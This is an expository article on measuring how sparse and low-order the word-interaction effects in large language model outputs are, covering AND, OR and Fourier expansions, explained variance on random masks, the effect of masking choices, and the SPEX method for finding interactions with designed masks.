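# Measuring interaction sparsity in large language models with hundreds of input tokens

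## Writing a model's output as a sum of interactions

A large language model computes its output from all the words of a prompt together. A common way to find out which words matter is to hide some of them, run the model again and record how the output changes. Most methods that do this give each word its own score. These scores miss the joint effects of words, as in a double negative, so some researchers also measure *interactions*, which are effects of a group of words that differ from the sum of the effects of its parts. Even a short prompt contains many groups of words, but several studies report that a few dozen groups account for nearly all of the change in the output. Most of the detailed evidence comes from prompts divided into ten or twenty pieces. It is harder to establish whether the claim also holds for prompts of several hundred words or sentences, and testing it requires an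 exact definition of the terms in the sum of interactions.

### Input units, masks and the value function

The analysis first divides the prompt into n *input units*, each of which an experimenter keeps or hides as a whole. The running example in *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) is the film-review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", whose units are its six words. Units can be larger in longer prompts. The same paper uses sentences as units for questions about several Wikipedia articles, and whole documents when a model answers from retrieved texts.

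A *mask* is a choice of which units to keep. The experimenter replaces the others with a neutral token, such as the model's token for unknown words, and runs the model. Each run is called a *query*. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces a word's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model, with a fixed baseline vector meant to carry no information. Either way, each unit is either kept or replaced, so six words allow 2⁶ = 64 masks and n units allow 2ⁿ.

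The *value function* f assigns each mask a single number read from the model's output. For a sentiment classifier, this number is usually the logit of the positive class, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. For generated text, Kang and colleagues use the average log-probability per token that the model assigns, given only the masked prompt, to its original answer to the full prompt. Lou and colleagues use the log-odds of a single next token, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the token's probability.

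This choice affects which interactions appear. Suppose that two words each add 2 to the log-odds of some next token, starting from even odds. The words do not interact on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, the output rises from 0.50 to 0.88 with either word and to 0.98 with both. This is 0.28 less than if the two separate gains were added together, so the pair has a negative interaction. The number of interactions a model has on a prompt therefore depends on the value function.

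In the formulas below, S is the set of units that the experimenter keeps, as in *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), the successor to SPEX. The SPEX paper uses S inconsistently within one section, first for the words to replace and a few lines later for the words that stay. This doesn't affect the size of a Fourier coefficient, because exchanging kept and hidden units only flips the sign of coefficients for groups with an odd number of units. For AND interactions, the exchange can also change the size.

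### Two exact expansions

An *AND interaction* is a term that counts only when every unit of its group is present. The output for a mask S is then the sum of the terms whose groups lie wholly inside S:

$$f(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S} I(T), \qquad I(S)=\sum_{R\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|R|}\,f(R)$$

The bars denote the number of units in a set. The second formula can be derived from the first by starting with the empty mask and keeping more units at each step. With everything hidden, only the constant I(∅) is active, so it equals f(∅). Keeping one unit adds one unknown term, which must equal the change from f(∅). Keeping two units adds another, which equals the output minus the constant and the two single-unit terms. The same subtraction gives each larger term, up to the full prompt. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same formula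 for masked sentences and notes that the resulting sum matches the model's score on all 2ⁿ of them. The terms are also called Möbius coefficients or Harsanyi dividends, a name from game theory.

The second expansion uses parity functions in place of AND terms. The parity function of a group T equals +1 when the mask keeps an even number of its units and −1 when it keeps an odd number. The weight of that function is the *Fourier coefficient* F(T):

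$$f(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T), \qquad F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,f(S)$$

Both sums run over all 2ⁿ sets of units. The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) prove that every real-valued function of n two-state inputs has exactly one such expansion. They also prove that the parity functions are orthonormal, meaning that, averaged over all masks, the product of two different parity functions is 0 and the square of each is 1. Each coefficient is therefore the average, over all masks, of the output times a sign.

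To pass from one expansion to the other, let m equal 1 for a kept unit and 0 for a hidden one. The parity function of T is the product of the factors (1 − 2m) over its units. Multiplying the product out gives one AND term for every subset S of T, with weight (−2) to the power |S|. Collecting the contributions to each S yields the conversion that both SPEX papers use:

$$I(S)=(-2)^{|S|}\sum_{T\supseteq S}F(T)$$

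Either complete sum reproduces the output exactly by construction. There are 2ⁿ outputs and 2ⁿ coefficients, and the same formulas would reproduce a list of random numbers, so the exact fit is not a finding about language models. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) calls this fit "universal matching" and offers it as one of two reasons to trust the explanation. The other reason, which could turn out to be false, is that a small part of the sum is nearly as good as the whole.

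### "Never" and "fails"

An example with two units shows how differently the expansions divide up the same behaviour. Let the value function be a sentiment score that is 0 with neither "never" nor "fails" present, −1 with "never" alone, −2 with "fails" alone and 2 with both. These numbers are invented, but *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern for the full review sentence in a version of the language model BERT trained to classify sentiment. Each of the two words had a strongly negative term, and the pair had a strongly positive one. The whole sentence scored +0.98, and masking "never" lowered the score to −0.96.

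| Set of units | Output when exactly these are kept | AND interaction of the set | Fourier coefficient of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| "never" | −1 | −1 | −0.75 |
| "fails" | −2 | −2 | −0.25 |
| both | 2 | 5 | 1.25 |

The AND interaction of the pair is 2 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 5, because the two words' separate effects add up to −3 but the output with both words is 2. The pair's Fourier coefficient is (0 + 1 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1.25. No larger group contains the pair, so the conversion gives (−2)² × 1.25 = 5. For "never" alone, the conversion gives −2 × (−0.75 + 1.25) = −1, which also matches the table.

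Single words have quite different values in the two columns. The AND term for "never" is its effect when everything else is hidden, which is −1. Its Fourier coefficient reflects its effect averaged over the states of the other word. Adding "never" lowers the score by 1 when "fails" is absent and raises it by 4 when "fails" is present, an average of +1.5, which is −2 times the coefficient. (The minus sign is there because, by convention, a unit's parity function is negative when the unit is kept.) Calculated the same way, the average effect of "fails" is +0.5. A method that gives each word one averaged score would therefore score both words as positive, although each is negative by itself. Kang and colleagues describe this error in the SPEX paper, where methods that score single words assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails".

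The expansions also behave differently when terms are dropped. Without the pair term, the AND sum is still exact for three of the four masks but wrong by 5 on the full text, while the Fourier sum is wrong by 1.25 on every mask. The Fourier sum's total squared error is 6.25, compared with 25 for the AND sum, and no formula without a pair term can have a smaller one. Because the Fourier terms are orthonormal for any number of units, dropping some of them always leaves the best least-squares fit that the remaining terms allow, without any change to their weights.

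Another reason to work with Fourier coefficients is that they are less sensitive to measurement error. An AND interaction among five units adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so errors of 0.1 in each could add up to 3.2. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so the same errors would change it by at most 0.1. In the SPEX paper, Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm based on AND terms fails in practice because it amplifies errors in this way. They fit the Fourier form and then convert it to AND interactions if needed.

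For a pair of words in a 300-word text, the AND interaction formula uses only the model's outputs on prompts that keep at most those two words. These prompts are unusual, and an interaction measured on them may be a poor guide to the model's output when only a few words are missing. The exact expansion makes up for this with higher-order terms, but there are far too many of them to compute.

### Order, sparse and low-order

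The *order* of an interaction is the number of units in its group. An output is *sparse* if a formula with few non-zero terms approximates it well, and *low-order* if terms with few units each are enough. Papers often state the two properties together, though neither implies the other. The parity function of all 300 words of a text is sparse because it has only one non-zero Fourier coefficient, but that coefficient has order 300. An output with a small interaction between every pair of the 300 words, and none of higher order, is low-order but needs 44,850 pair terms.

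Sparsity is usually defined loosely. In the SPEX paper, for example, a value function is sparse if its Fourier coefficients are close to zero for most groups. With 300 units there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ groups, so a formula with a billion terms would easily meet that condition but be useless as an explanation. A better measure is the absolute number of terms needed to reach a stated accuracy. Accuracy is usually given as explained variance, the share of the output's variation over masks that the formula predicts.

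Whether a model's output is sparse also depends on the expansion used to write it. *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2020) studies several expansions for functions of sets and shows that an output can be sparse in one and dense in another. In one of the paper's examples, the output is 1 if any unit is present and 0 if none is. A single *OR interaction*, a term that counts when at least one unit of its group is present, describes this output completely, whereas every coefficient in the parity expansion is nonzero. The AND expansion is almost as dense, with 2ⁿ − 1 terms for n units, each with a coefficient of +1 or −1.

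The expansions also differ in how well a few terms approximate the output. After division by 2ⁿ, all the Fourier coefficients in this example are tiny except the constant, because the output is 1 on every mask but one. The constant alone is an excellent approximation on average and fails only on the empty prompt. The AND terms stay as large as before, and a few of them would approximate the output poorly on most masks. Studies from 2026 that combine AND and OR terms, such as those of Lou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, can therefore count a different number of important terms than a Fourier analysis of the same model, and the two counts are not directly comparable.

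Converting between AND and Fourier terms preserves the highest order. If every Fourier coefficient above order d is zero, so is every AND interaction above order d, because the conversion formula has only zeros to sum for those larger groups. The reverse also holds. The number of terms can still grow, since one AND interaction of order d expands into 2ᵈ parity functions, which is 8 for a group of three and over a million for a group of twenty. This is one reason sparsity is most useful in practice when the order is also low.

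### From ten units to three hundred

If an output is both sparse and low-order, a short list of terms could stand in for the model on that prompt. A person could check a few dozen terms, see which words or passages matter only in combination, and predict the output for masks that nobody has run. Butler and colleagues mention a physician who uses a language model in diagnosis and has to explain the resulting decision to a patient. The list would hold only for one prompt and one value function, and it would show which combinations of inputs matter but not how the network computes its output from them.

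The claim can be tested directly on small inputs. Ten units have 1,024 masks, so an experimenter can run every one, compute every coefficient and count the large ones. Zhang and colleagues did this for ten words or phrases from each prompt and found between about 10 and 79 salient interactions on average, depending on the model. A complete calculation is still possible for about twenty units, which have roughly a million masks. In 2024, Kang and colleagues did this for two BERT models and a breast-cancer classifier, and found that a few thousand AND terms reconstructed the outputs almost perfectly.

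These results do not establish how many terms an input of 300 units would need. Ten units give 2,048 candidate terms (1,024 AND and 1,024 OR), so a hundred terms is about 5 per cent of them. If that percentage stayed constant as inputs grew, twenty units would already need around 100,000 terms, whereas a constant number of terms would mean a hundred even at 300 units. The number might also grow in proportion to the length of the text, or to the number of pairs of words in it. A count at one input size is not enough to decide between these possibilities, and the results at ten and twenty units do not form a growth curve because they come from different models, tasks and expansions.

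The direct test is out of reach for long inputs, and restricting the order helps less than one might expect. The number of groups of up to d units grows roughly as n to the power d:

| Input units | Masks | Groups of up to 2 units | Groups of up to 3 units | Groups of up to 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 55 | 175 | 637 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 210 | 1,350 | 21,699 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 5,050 | 166,750 | about 79 million |
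| 300 | about 10⁹⁰ | 45,150 | about 4.5 million | about 20 billion |

Butler and colleagues give the number of possible order-five interactions among 100 units as 100⁵, or ten billion. That figure counts every ordering of the same five units separately and allows repeats; there are about 75 million distinct groups of five. That is still too many for a method that has to list every group before it starts fitting. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that regression formulas with one weight per group become impractical for long inputs or high orders.

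For a prompt of several hundred units, the evidence has to be indirect. The experimenter queries the model on a tiny sample of the possible masks, fits a short formula, called a *surrogate*, to the outputs, and then tests it on masks not used in the fitting. If the surrogate predicts those outputs accurately, a short approximation exists. A failure is harder to interpret, because the output may need more terms or the search may have missed the few that matter.

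## How explained variance is measured and what it depends on

Explained variance compares a surrogate's errors with those of the simplest possible prediction, a constant. Let f̂ be the surrogate and f̄ the average of the model's output over all masks. Then

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_S \big(f(S)-\hat f(S)\big)^2}{\sum_S \big(f(S)-\bar f\big)^2}$$

where both sums run over all 2ⁿ masks and every mask has the same weight. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues both use this definition, under the name faithfulness. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and a surrogate that always predicts the average scores 0. The score has no lower limit, so it is negative whenever the errors are larger than the output's own variation.

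R² is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how much the output changes. Masking might shift the log-probability of the answer by 0.01 on one prompt and by 10 on another, and a surrogate could score 0.9 on both. Averaging R² over prompts gives both prompts equal weight.

### Variance as a sum of squared coefficients

The Fourier expansion turns R² into simple bookkeeping. Squaring the expansion of f and averaging over all masks leaves only the squared coefficients, because the parity functions are orthonormal. This is Parseval's identity:

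$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_S f(S)^2=\sum_T F(T)^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(f)=\sum_{T\neq\emptyset}F(T)^2$$

The second equation follows from the first because the average output is the constant coefficient F(∅). Every group of units therefore has a share of the variance, and the shares add up to 1. In the example of "never" and "fails", the non-constant coefficients were −0.75, −0.25 and 1.25, so the variance is 0.5625 + 0.0625 + 1.5625 = 2.1875. The two single words together account for 2/7 of it, and the pair accounts for 5/7.

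The same identity applies to the error f − f̂. If F̂(T) is the weight that the surrogate gives to group T, then

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_T \big(F(T)-\hat F(T)\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

A surrogate of order d has no terms for groups of more than d units, so it cannot remove their squared coefficients from the numerator. It can remove all the others by using the true coefficients as weights. The best surrogate of order d therefore keeps exactly the Fourier coefficients up to order d, and its R² is the sum of their variance shares. Kang and colleagues give this proof in an appendix to the SPEX paper. (Their version leaves out the factor 2ⁿ, which has no effect on which surrogate is best.)

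For the two words, the best additive model has an R² of 2/7, or about 0.29. The best formula with a given number of terms instead keeps the largest coefficients, whatever their interaction order. With one term besides the constant, it keeps the pair term and has an R² of 0.71. Adding the term for "never" raises R² to 0.97, and adding the term for "fails" raises it to 1.

### Fresh masks and the lower bound

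For long prompts, experimenters estimate R² from a random sample of masks in which each unit has a 50% chance of being kept. Kang and colleagues use 10,000 test masks per prompt, and Butler and colleagues use 1,000. Either sample size is adequate. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, an estimated R² of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.01 with 1,000 masks and 0.004 with 10,000, regardless of prompt length.

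The test masks have to be new, because a surrogate with many weights can reproduce the outputs used to fit it without being able to predict others. For a 300-word text, a formula with a constant and a weight for every word and every pair of words has 45,151 weights. Fitted to 10,000 queries, it could match all 10,000 outputs exactly, even if they were random numbers. With random outputs, its R² would be 1 on those masks and no better than 0 on new ones. Tuning can cause a milder form of the same problem. Butler and colleagues therefore choose their surrogate's settings by five-fold cross-validation, which means fitting on four fifths of the training queries, scoring on the remaining fifth, and repeating until each fifth has been used for scoring.

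A low score on fresh masks is harder to interpret than a high one because, in the formula for R² above, the shortfall combines the squared coefficients of groups that the surrogate leaves out with the squared errors in the weights of groups that it includes. Suppose a search on the two-word example finds "never" and the pair, but estimates the pair's coefficient as 1.0 instead of 1.25. The missing "fails" term and the wrong weight each add 0.0625 to the squared error. R² is then 0.94, although the best formula of the same length scores 0.97. Apart from sampling error, the R² of a fitted surrogate is therefore a lower bound on what a formula with that many terms could reach, and the gap might be small or large.

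### Random masks are far from the full prompt

A random mask of a 300-word text keeps about 150 words, and 95 per cent of such masks keep between 133 and 167. The test sample will practically never contain the full prompt, or the prompt with only a few words missing. This matters most for interactions among many units. An AND term over d units is active in only 1 in 2ᵈ random masks. A term of weight 1 therefore contributes a variance of 2⁻ᵈ(1 − 2⁻ᵈ):

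| Units in the AND term | Share of random masks where it is active | Variance it contributes | Share of that variance in single units | Share in single units and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.25 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 0.19 | 67% | 100% |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 0.11 | 43% | 86% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 0.030 | 16% | 48% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.001 | 1% | 5% |

An output might rise by 1 if one particular word is present and by another 1 if ten other words are all present. The best additive model of this output would have an R² of 0.996 on random masks, but on the full prompt it would predict about 1.01 when the true output is 2. More than a third of samples of 1,000 test masks would contain no mask that keeps all ten words, so the test could easily fail to reveal the error.

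The result changes if the experimenter keeps each word with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. All ten words are then present in 35 per cent of masks, and the best additive model for the same output scores only 0.71. Both scores are correct, but they apply to different sets of prompts. Uniform masks have a mathematical advantage because the parity functions are orthonormal only when all masks are equally likely. With other mask distributions, the squared coefficients no longer add up to the variance.

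Older methods for scoring single units weight the masks differently, which complicates comparisons with them. LIME fits a linear formula that gives more weight to masks close to the original prompt. SHAP, based on the Shapley value from game theory, gives most weight to masks that hide very few or nearly all of the units. Its scores must add up to the difference between the outputs on the full and the empty prompt. In the two-word example, they equal the average effects calculated earlier, 1.5 for "never" and 0.5 for "fails". Starting from the empty prompt, these scores predict 0, 1.5, 0.5 and 2, while the true outputs are 0, −1, −2 and 2. The predictions are exact on the empty and full texts but off by 2.5 on the other two, so the R² is −3/7. The additive model with the best R² uses the same two word effects with a lower starting value, and is off by 1.25 on every mask, including the full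 text. Butler and colleagues note that SHAP can also have a negative R² on long inputs. A negative R² reflects any interactions that SHAP leaves out, but also the fact that SHAP isn't fitted to maximize R².

Kang and colleagues also run a removal test, which uses inputs closer to the real prompt. They use the surrogate to choose the r units whose removal should change the output most, hide those units and record how much the model's output changes. This checks whether the surrogate can find influential units. It doesn't check whether the surrogate predicted the size of the change, so it complements R² but cannot replace it.

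### One interaction in several bases

The last two columns of the table above follow from writing an AND term in the Fourier basis. Let D be the group of d units, mᵢ the indicator that unit i is kept, and χ_T the parity function of T, so that χ equals 1 − 2mᵢ for a single unit. An AND term is the product of the indicators mᵢ, and an OR term is 1 minus the product of (1 − mᵢ). Multiplying these out gives

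$$\prod_{i\in D} m_i=\frac{1}{2^d}\sum_{T\subseteq D}(-1)^{|T|}\chi_T, \qquad 1-\prod_{i\in D}(1-m_i)=1-\frac{1}{2^d}\sum_{T\subseteq D}\chi_T$$

The 2ᵈ coefficients all have magnitude 2⁻ᵈ, except the constant of the OR term, which is 1 − 2⁻ᵈ. Each order's share of the variance is therefore proportional to the number of subsets of that size. An AND of three words has three single words, three pairs and one triple, so the single words account for 3/7 of the variance even though no word has any effect without the other two.

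A statement such as "single words explain 43 per cent of the variance" therefore describes the best additive prediction over random masks. It does not show that 43 per cent of the model's behaviour consists of separate word effects, and the AND expansion of the same output has no single-word terms. Similarly, a surrogate limited to pairs scores 0.86 on this output without representing the one interaction that produces it.

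Converting a surrogate to another basis leaves its predictions unchanged, and with them its R². Only the list of terms changes. Butler and colleagues derive the formula for OR terms, which for a non-empty group T is

$$I_{\mathrm{OR}}(T)=-(-2)^{|T|}\sum_{S\supseteq T}(-1)^{|S|}F(S)$$

In the two-word example, the OR terms are +4 for "never", +3 for "fails" and −5 for the pair, whereas the AND terms were −1, −2 and +5. A single word's AND term is its effect when everything else is hidden, and its OR term is its effect when everything else is kept. Both lists are exact, but each word has a negative AND term and a positive OR term, so anyone reporting that "never" has a negative effect has to say which kind of term they mean.

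Studies that combine AND and OR terms must also choose how to divide the output between them. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual procedure. For every mask, the method splits the output into two parts, half the output plus an adjustable number and half the output minus the same number. It expands the first part in AND terms and the second in OR terms. An optimiser then sets the adjustable numbers, one per mask, to make the terms as sparse as possible. The two parts always add up to the original output, so adjusting the split does not reduce accuracy, and it can shorten the list of terms considerably. The resulting count is the length of the shortest list the optimiser found, and a different penalty or starting point might give a different count.

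The paper's second adjustment removes small errors in the output before the calculation because the terms are very sensitive to them. The resulting count therefore depends on how much of the output the method treats as noise.

### Probabilities, logarithms and log-odds

Multiplying the output by a nonzero constant or adding a constant to it does not change R². Other transformations can change it a lot, because interactions depend on the scale of the value function. Suppose the probability of an answer is 0.1 with two words hidden, 0.2 with either word shown and 0.4 with both shown. On the probability scale, the pair has an AND interaction of 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.1. On the log-probability scale, each word adds log 2 whether or not the other is present, so the interaction is zero. On the log-odds scale, the interaction is about 0.17.

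If each word doubles the probability, an additive model of the log-probability is perfect for any number of words. The best additive model of the probability itself scores 0.95 with two words, but only 0.67 with eight, which raise the probability from 0.001 when none are present to 0.256 when all are. On the probability scale, all 255 groups of these eight words have non-zero coefficients. The additive scores of two studies are therefore comparable only if both use the same scale.

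Nguyen (2026) argues more generally, in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, that an importance score for a part of the input has no fixed meaning until the analyst states five things: the score read from the model, what stays fixed, the output to be explained, how the model generates it, and which features can receive importance. The SPEX experiments on question answering, for example, keep the original answer fixed. Asking the model for a new answer under each mask would measure something different. In the questions about Wikipedia articles, only the articles' sentences count as units, so the variance excludes any effect of masking the question.

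Fixing the answer may reduce the variance that masks can produce, because a language model predicts each token of an answer from the answer's earlier tokens as well as from the prompt. Nguyen tested OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, on 120 factual questions using Integrated Gradients, which distributes a score over the input with the help of the model's gradients. The model's own previous tokens received 29 per cent of the importance for the next token, compared with 25 per cent for the question. This measurement involves no masking and doesn't carry over directly to R², but it suggests that the later tokens of a fixed answer may depend less on the prompt than the first ones.

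### What stands in for a hidden word

The experimenter also has to decide what the model receives in place of a hidden unit. In the SPEX and ProxySPEX experiments, the masked prompts contain the token for unknown words about as often as real words, and few training texts look like that. The model's output on such a prompt could reflect the missing information, the effect of an unusual input, or both.

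Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measure how much this choice can matter for explanations that rank single tokens. They test seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English classification tasks, with 500 examples each. They rank the tokens of each text with two standard methods, one based on the model's attention weights and one on its gradients. They then keep the top 20 per cent and alter the rest by either deletion or retrieval infill. Deletion removes the other tokens, which leaves a short, broken text. Retrieval infill replaces them with tokens from other examples, after filtering out tokens that would give away the answer. The score is the fraction of the original prediction that remains, with the prediction for an empty text as the baseline. They repeat the procedure with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The *win rate* is the share of these random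 sets that score lower than the chosen tokens.

One of their examples is the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which the model scores as 0.78 positive, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. Keeping "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the rest gives 0.72, which preserves 79 per cent of the difference from the empty text. Replacing the other words by infill instead gives 0.61, which preserves 39 per cent. The win rate for the same two words falls from 92 to 68 per cent.

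The largest gap between deletion and infill in the full comparison is 44 percentage points, for Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The attention-based ranking has a win rate of 86.4 per cent under deletion and 42.6 per cent under infill, which is worse than random. This case is extreme, and Qwen 2.5 scores about 77 per cent on the same task under both methods. Among short texts where deletion gives the higher rate, the median gap is 1.7 points. In 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task, switching methods moves the attention ranking's win rate across 55 per cent, the threshold Basu and Chakraborty set for positive evidence. On long film reviews, infill gives the higher rate for most models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it more than replacing its words does.

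Another test in the same paper is closer to the SPEX method. On 100 short film-review sentences with the older model GPT-2, the attention ranking has a win rate of 59.8 per cent when the other words are deleted, but only 12.9 per cent when they are replaced with the unknown-word token. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that such masks produce degenerate outputs in models that generate text from left to right, and exclude them from their main experiments. Their win rate counts ties as losses, so the low figure could mean that GPT-2 gave nearly the same output whichever words remained. Kang and colleagues use the unknown-word token for Llama models, which also generate text from left to right. The GPT-2 result is a reason to check whether newer models react the same way, though one small test can't show that they do.

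These win rates show that the choice of replacement can reverse a conclusion about which tokens matter, but because they are not R² values, they don't measure how much that choice would change the variance shares of single units and interactions. Every replacement defines a different value function, with its own coefficients. A replacement could even make an output look simpler than it is. If each unknown-word token lowered the model's confidence by a fixed amount, every word in the prompt would receive the same single-unit effect regardless of its meaning, and the additive model would score higher. Repeating the same fit with two replacements would directly test the effect of this choice.

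Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They require a faithful attribution to have two properties. *Agreement* means that the scores predict what happens when someone changes the input. *Validity* means that the changes are of a kind that the model was trained on, or that its training explicitly accounted for. They argue that if a model was never trained on prompts with missing words, its output on a masked prompt shows how it extrapolates, not what the masked word contributed. Ordinary next-token training does not include such prompts. Their remedy is to train the model by masked diffusion, which hides each token with a probability that varies between 0 and 1 and teaches the model to restore the original text. A half-masked prompt is then a normal input. The researchers work for Guide Labs, which developed Steerling-8B,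 a model of this kind, so they have an interest in the conclusion that other models cannot be explained reliably after training.

The requirement is too strict for some uses of R² but reasonable for others. A surrogate that scores 0.9 on random masks describes how the model responds to those masked prompts, however the model was trained. Validity matters when someone uses the surrogate's terms to explain the output on the original, unmasked text. Even then, the explanation may be correct, though unproven, for a model that wasn't trained on masks, since models often handle unfamiliar inputs sensibly. Training a model on masks also doesn't guarantee that a surrogate will predict its output well. Basu and Chakraborty object to a related solution, fine-tuning a model on altered inputs before testing it, because this examines a different model from the one in use. For a model that already exists,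 they recommend comparing at least two replacements and treating any disagreement as uncertainty about the explanation.

### Terms as a share of all possible terms

Some papers report the number of terms in a surrogate as a share of all possible terms, but this share is very hard to interpret. Kang and colleagues, for example, state that only about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent of the Fourier coefficients in their surrogates are non-zero. In their results for film reviews of 8 to 15 words, the surrogate has about 370 terms on average, and the mean share of non-zero coefficients is 0.37. For reviews of 256 to 511 words, it has about 100 terms and the share is 5 × 10⁻⁷⁸. The number of terms fell by a factor of less than four, while the share fell by a factor of nearly 10⁷⁷. Almost all of the fall in the share comes from the growth of 2ⁿ, the number of possible terms. The R² of the surrogates also fell over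 the same range.

Any formula a computer could store would have a tiny share at such lengths, so the figure provides almost no information about sparsity. The zeros are also a property of the surrogate, not a measurement of the language model, because the fitting procedure assigns zero to every group it did not select, including groups whose true coefficients nobody has estimated.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that, for small inputs, the top 3 or 5 per cent of all AND and OR interactions reproduce a model's output on all 2ⁿ masks of n input units with minimal error. For ten units, 3 per cent is about 61 terms, which a person can read, but for 300 units it would be around 10⁸⁹ terms.

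A curve of R² against the absolute number of terms avoids both problems. Butler and colleagues provide one for two of their datasets by keeping only the largest coefficients of a fitted surrogate. About 200 coefficients match the R² of the full surrogate, though the full surrogate may not fully explain the model's output.

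## Finding a few interactions among hundreds of units with designed masks

Even if only a hundred of the 20 billion or so small groups in a 300-unit prompt have large Fourier coefficients, an experimenter has to find them without testing every group. SPEX uses masks designed so that a small set of model outputs gives sums of many coefficients, then identifies the coefficient that dominates each sum. Kang and colleagues took the main idea from digital communication, where a receiver recovers a short message from a distorted signal. SPEX fixes all its masks before the first query, so the model can process them in parallel.

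### Sorting coefficients into bins

To build a set of masks, SPEX draws b random rows of n binary digits, one digit per unit. Each of the 2ᵇ subsets of these rows gives a mask, which keeps a unit if an odd number of rows in the subset have a 1 in that unit's position.

With four units and the rows 1010 and 0101, the four combinations of the rows keep no units, units 1 and 3, units 2 and 4, or all four. If the output has only two non-zero Fourier coefficients, F({1,2}) = 2 and F({3}) = −1, then the outputs on these masks are 1, −1, −3 and 3, in that order.

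Four outputs cannot determine 16 coefficients, but they do determine four sums of coefficients. Give every group of units a label with one digit per row. The digit is 1 if the row contains an odd number of the group's units, and 0 otherwise. The group {1,2} has one unit in each row, so its label is 11. The group {3} has one unit in 1010 and none in 0101, so its label is 10. Groups with the same label have identical parity functions on these masks, and their coefficients can only appear added together. Such a collection of groups is a *bin*, and its sum is

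$$U(j)=\frac{1}{2^b}\sum_{\ell}(-1)^{\langle j,\ell\rangle}f(S_\ell)=\sum_{T\text{ in bin }j}F(T)$$

Here ℓ is a string of b digits showing which rows the mask S_ℓ combines, and ⟨j,ℓ⟩ is the number of positions where j and ℓ are both 1. The formula gives (1 + 1 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2 for bin 11 and (1 + 1 − 3 − 3)/4 = −1 for bin 10. The other two bins are 0.

Kang and colleagues use b = 8 in their main experiments, so each set has 256 masks and 256 bins. With 300 units, a bin contains about 2²⁹² groups, but if only a hundred or so coefficients are large, most bins contain at most one large coefficient. Because the rows are random, any two groups have a 1 in 256 chance of sharing a bin, even if they differ by a single unit.

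### Identifying the group in a bin

The value 2 in bin 11 could come from {1,2}, {1,4}, {2,3} or {3,4}. To find out which, SPEX repeats the set of masks with a *shift*, which switches certain units in every mask, from kept to hidden or from hidden to kept. If P is the set of switched units, the sum becomes

$$U_P(j)=\sum_{T\text{ in bin }j}(-1)^{|P\cap T|}F(T)$$

A coefficient therefore changes sign exactly when the shift switches an odd number of its units. The simplest plan is to shift one unit at a time:

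| Bin | No shift | Unit 1 shifted | Unit 2 shifted | Unit 3 shifted | Unit 4 shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 10, after adding F({1}) = 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Bin 11 changes sign for units 1 and 2, so it contains {1,2} with coefficient 2. Bin 10 changes sign only for unit 3, so it contains {3} with coefficient −1.

The last row of the table adds a third coefficient, F({1}) = 1, which also belongs in bin 10. Without a shift, the two coefficients in the bin cancel and it looks empty. Shifting unit 1 reverses the sign of only one of them, so the bin's value becomes −2. A shift can change the sign of a lone coefficient but not its size, so the change from 0 to −2 shows that the bin holds more than one coefficient.

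The example illustrates the method but saves few masks. Even though some of the shifted masks coincide, the five versions of the set use 12 of the 16 possible masks.

### Subtracting what has been found

To separate {1} from {3}, SPEX needs another set of masks with different rows. The original masks are set A, and the new masks, set B, have the rows 1100 and 0110. In set B, {1} is alone in bin 10, while {1,2} and {3} collide in bin 01. Group {3} therefore collides in both sets, so neither set can identify it directly.

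A term that shares a bin with others becomes identifiable once those others are subtracted. Set B gives F({1}) = 1. Subtracting this term from bin 10 of set A, with the appropriate sign for each shift, changes the bin's values from 0, −2, 0, 2, 0 to −1, −1, −1, 1, −1, which is the pattern of {3} with coefficient −1. Subtracting F({1,2}) from bin 01 of set B gives the same result. Each identified term can make others identifiable in this way, and the procedure repeats until no bin yields a new term.

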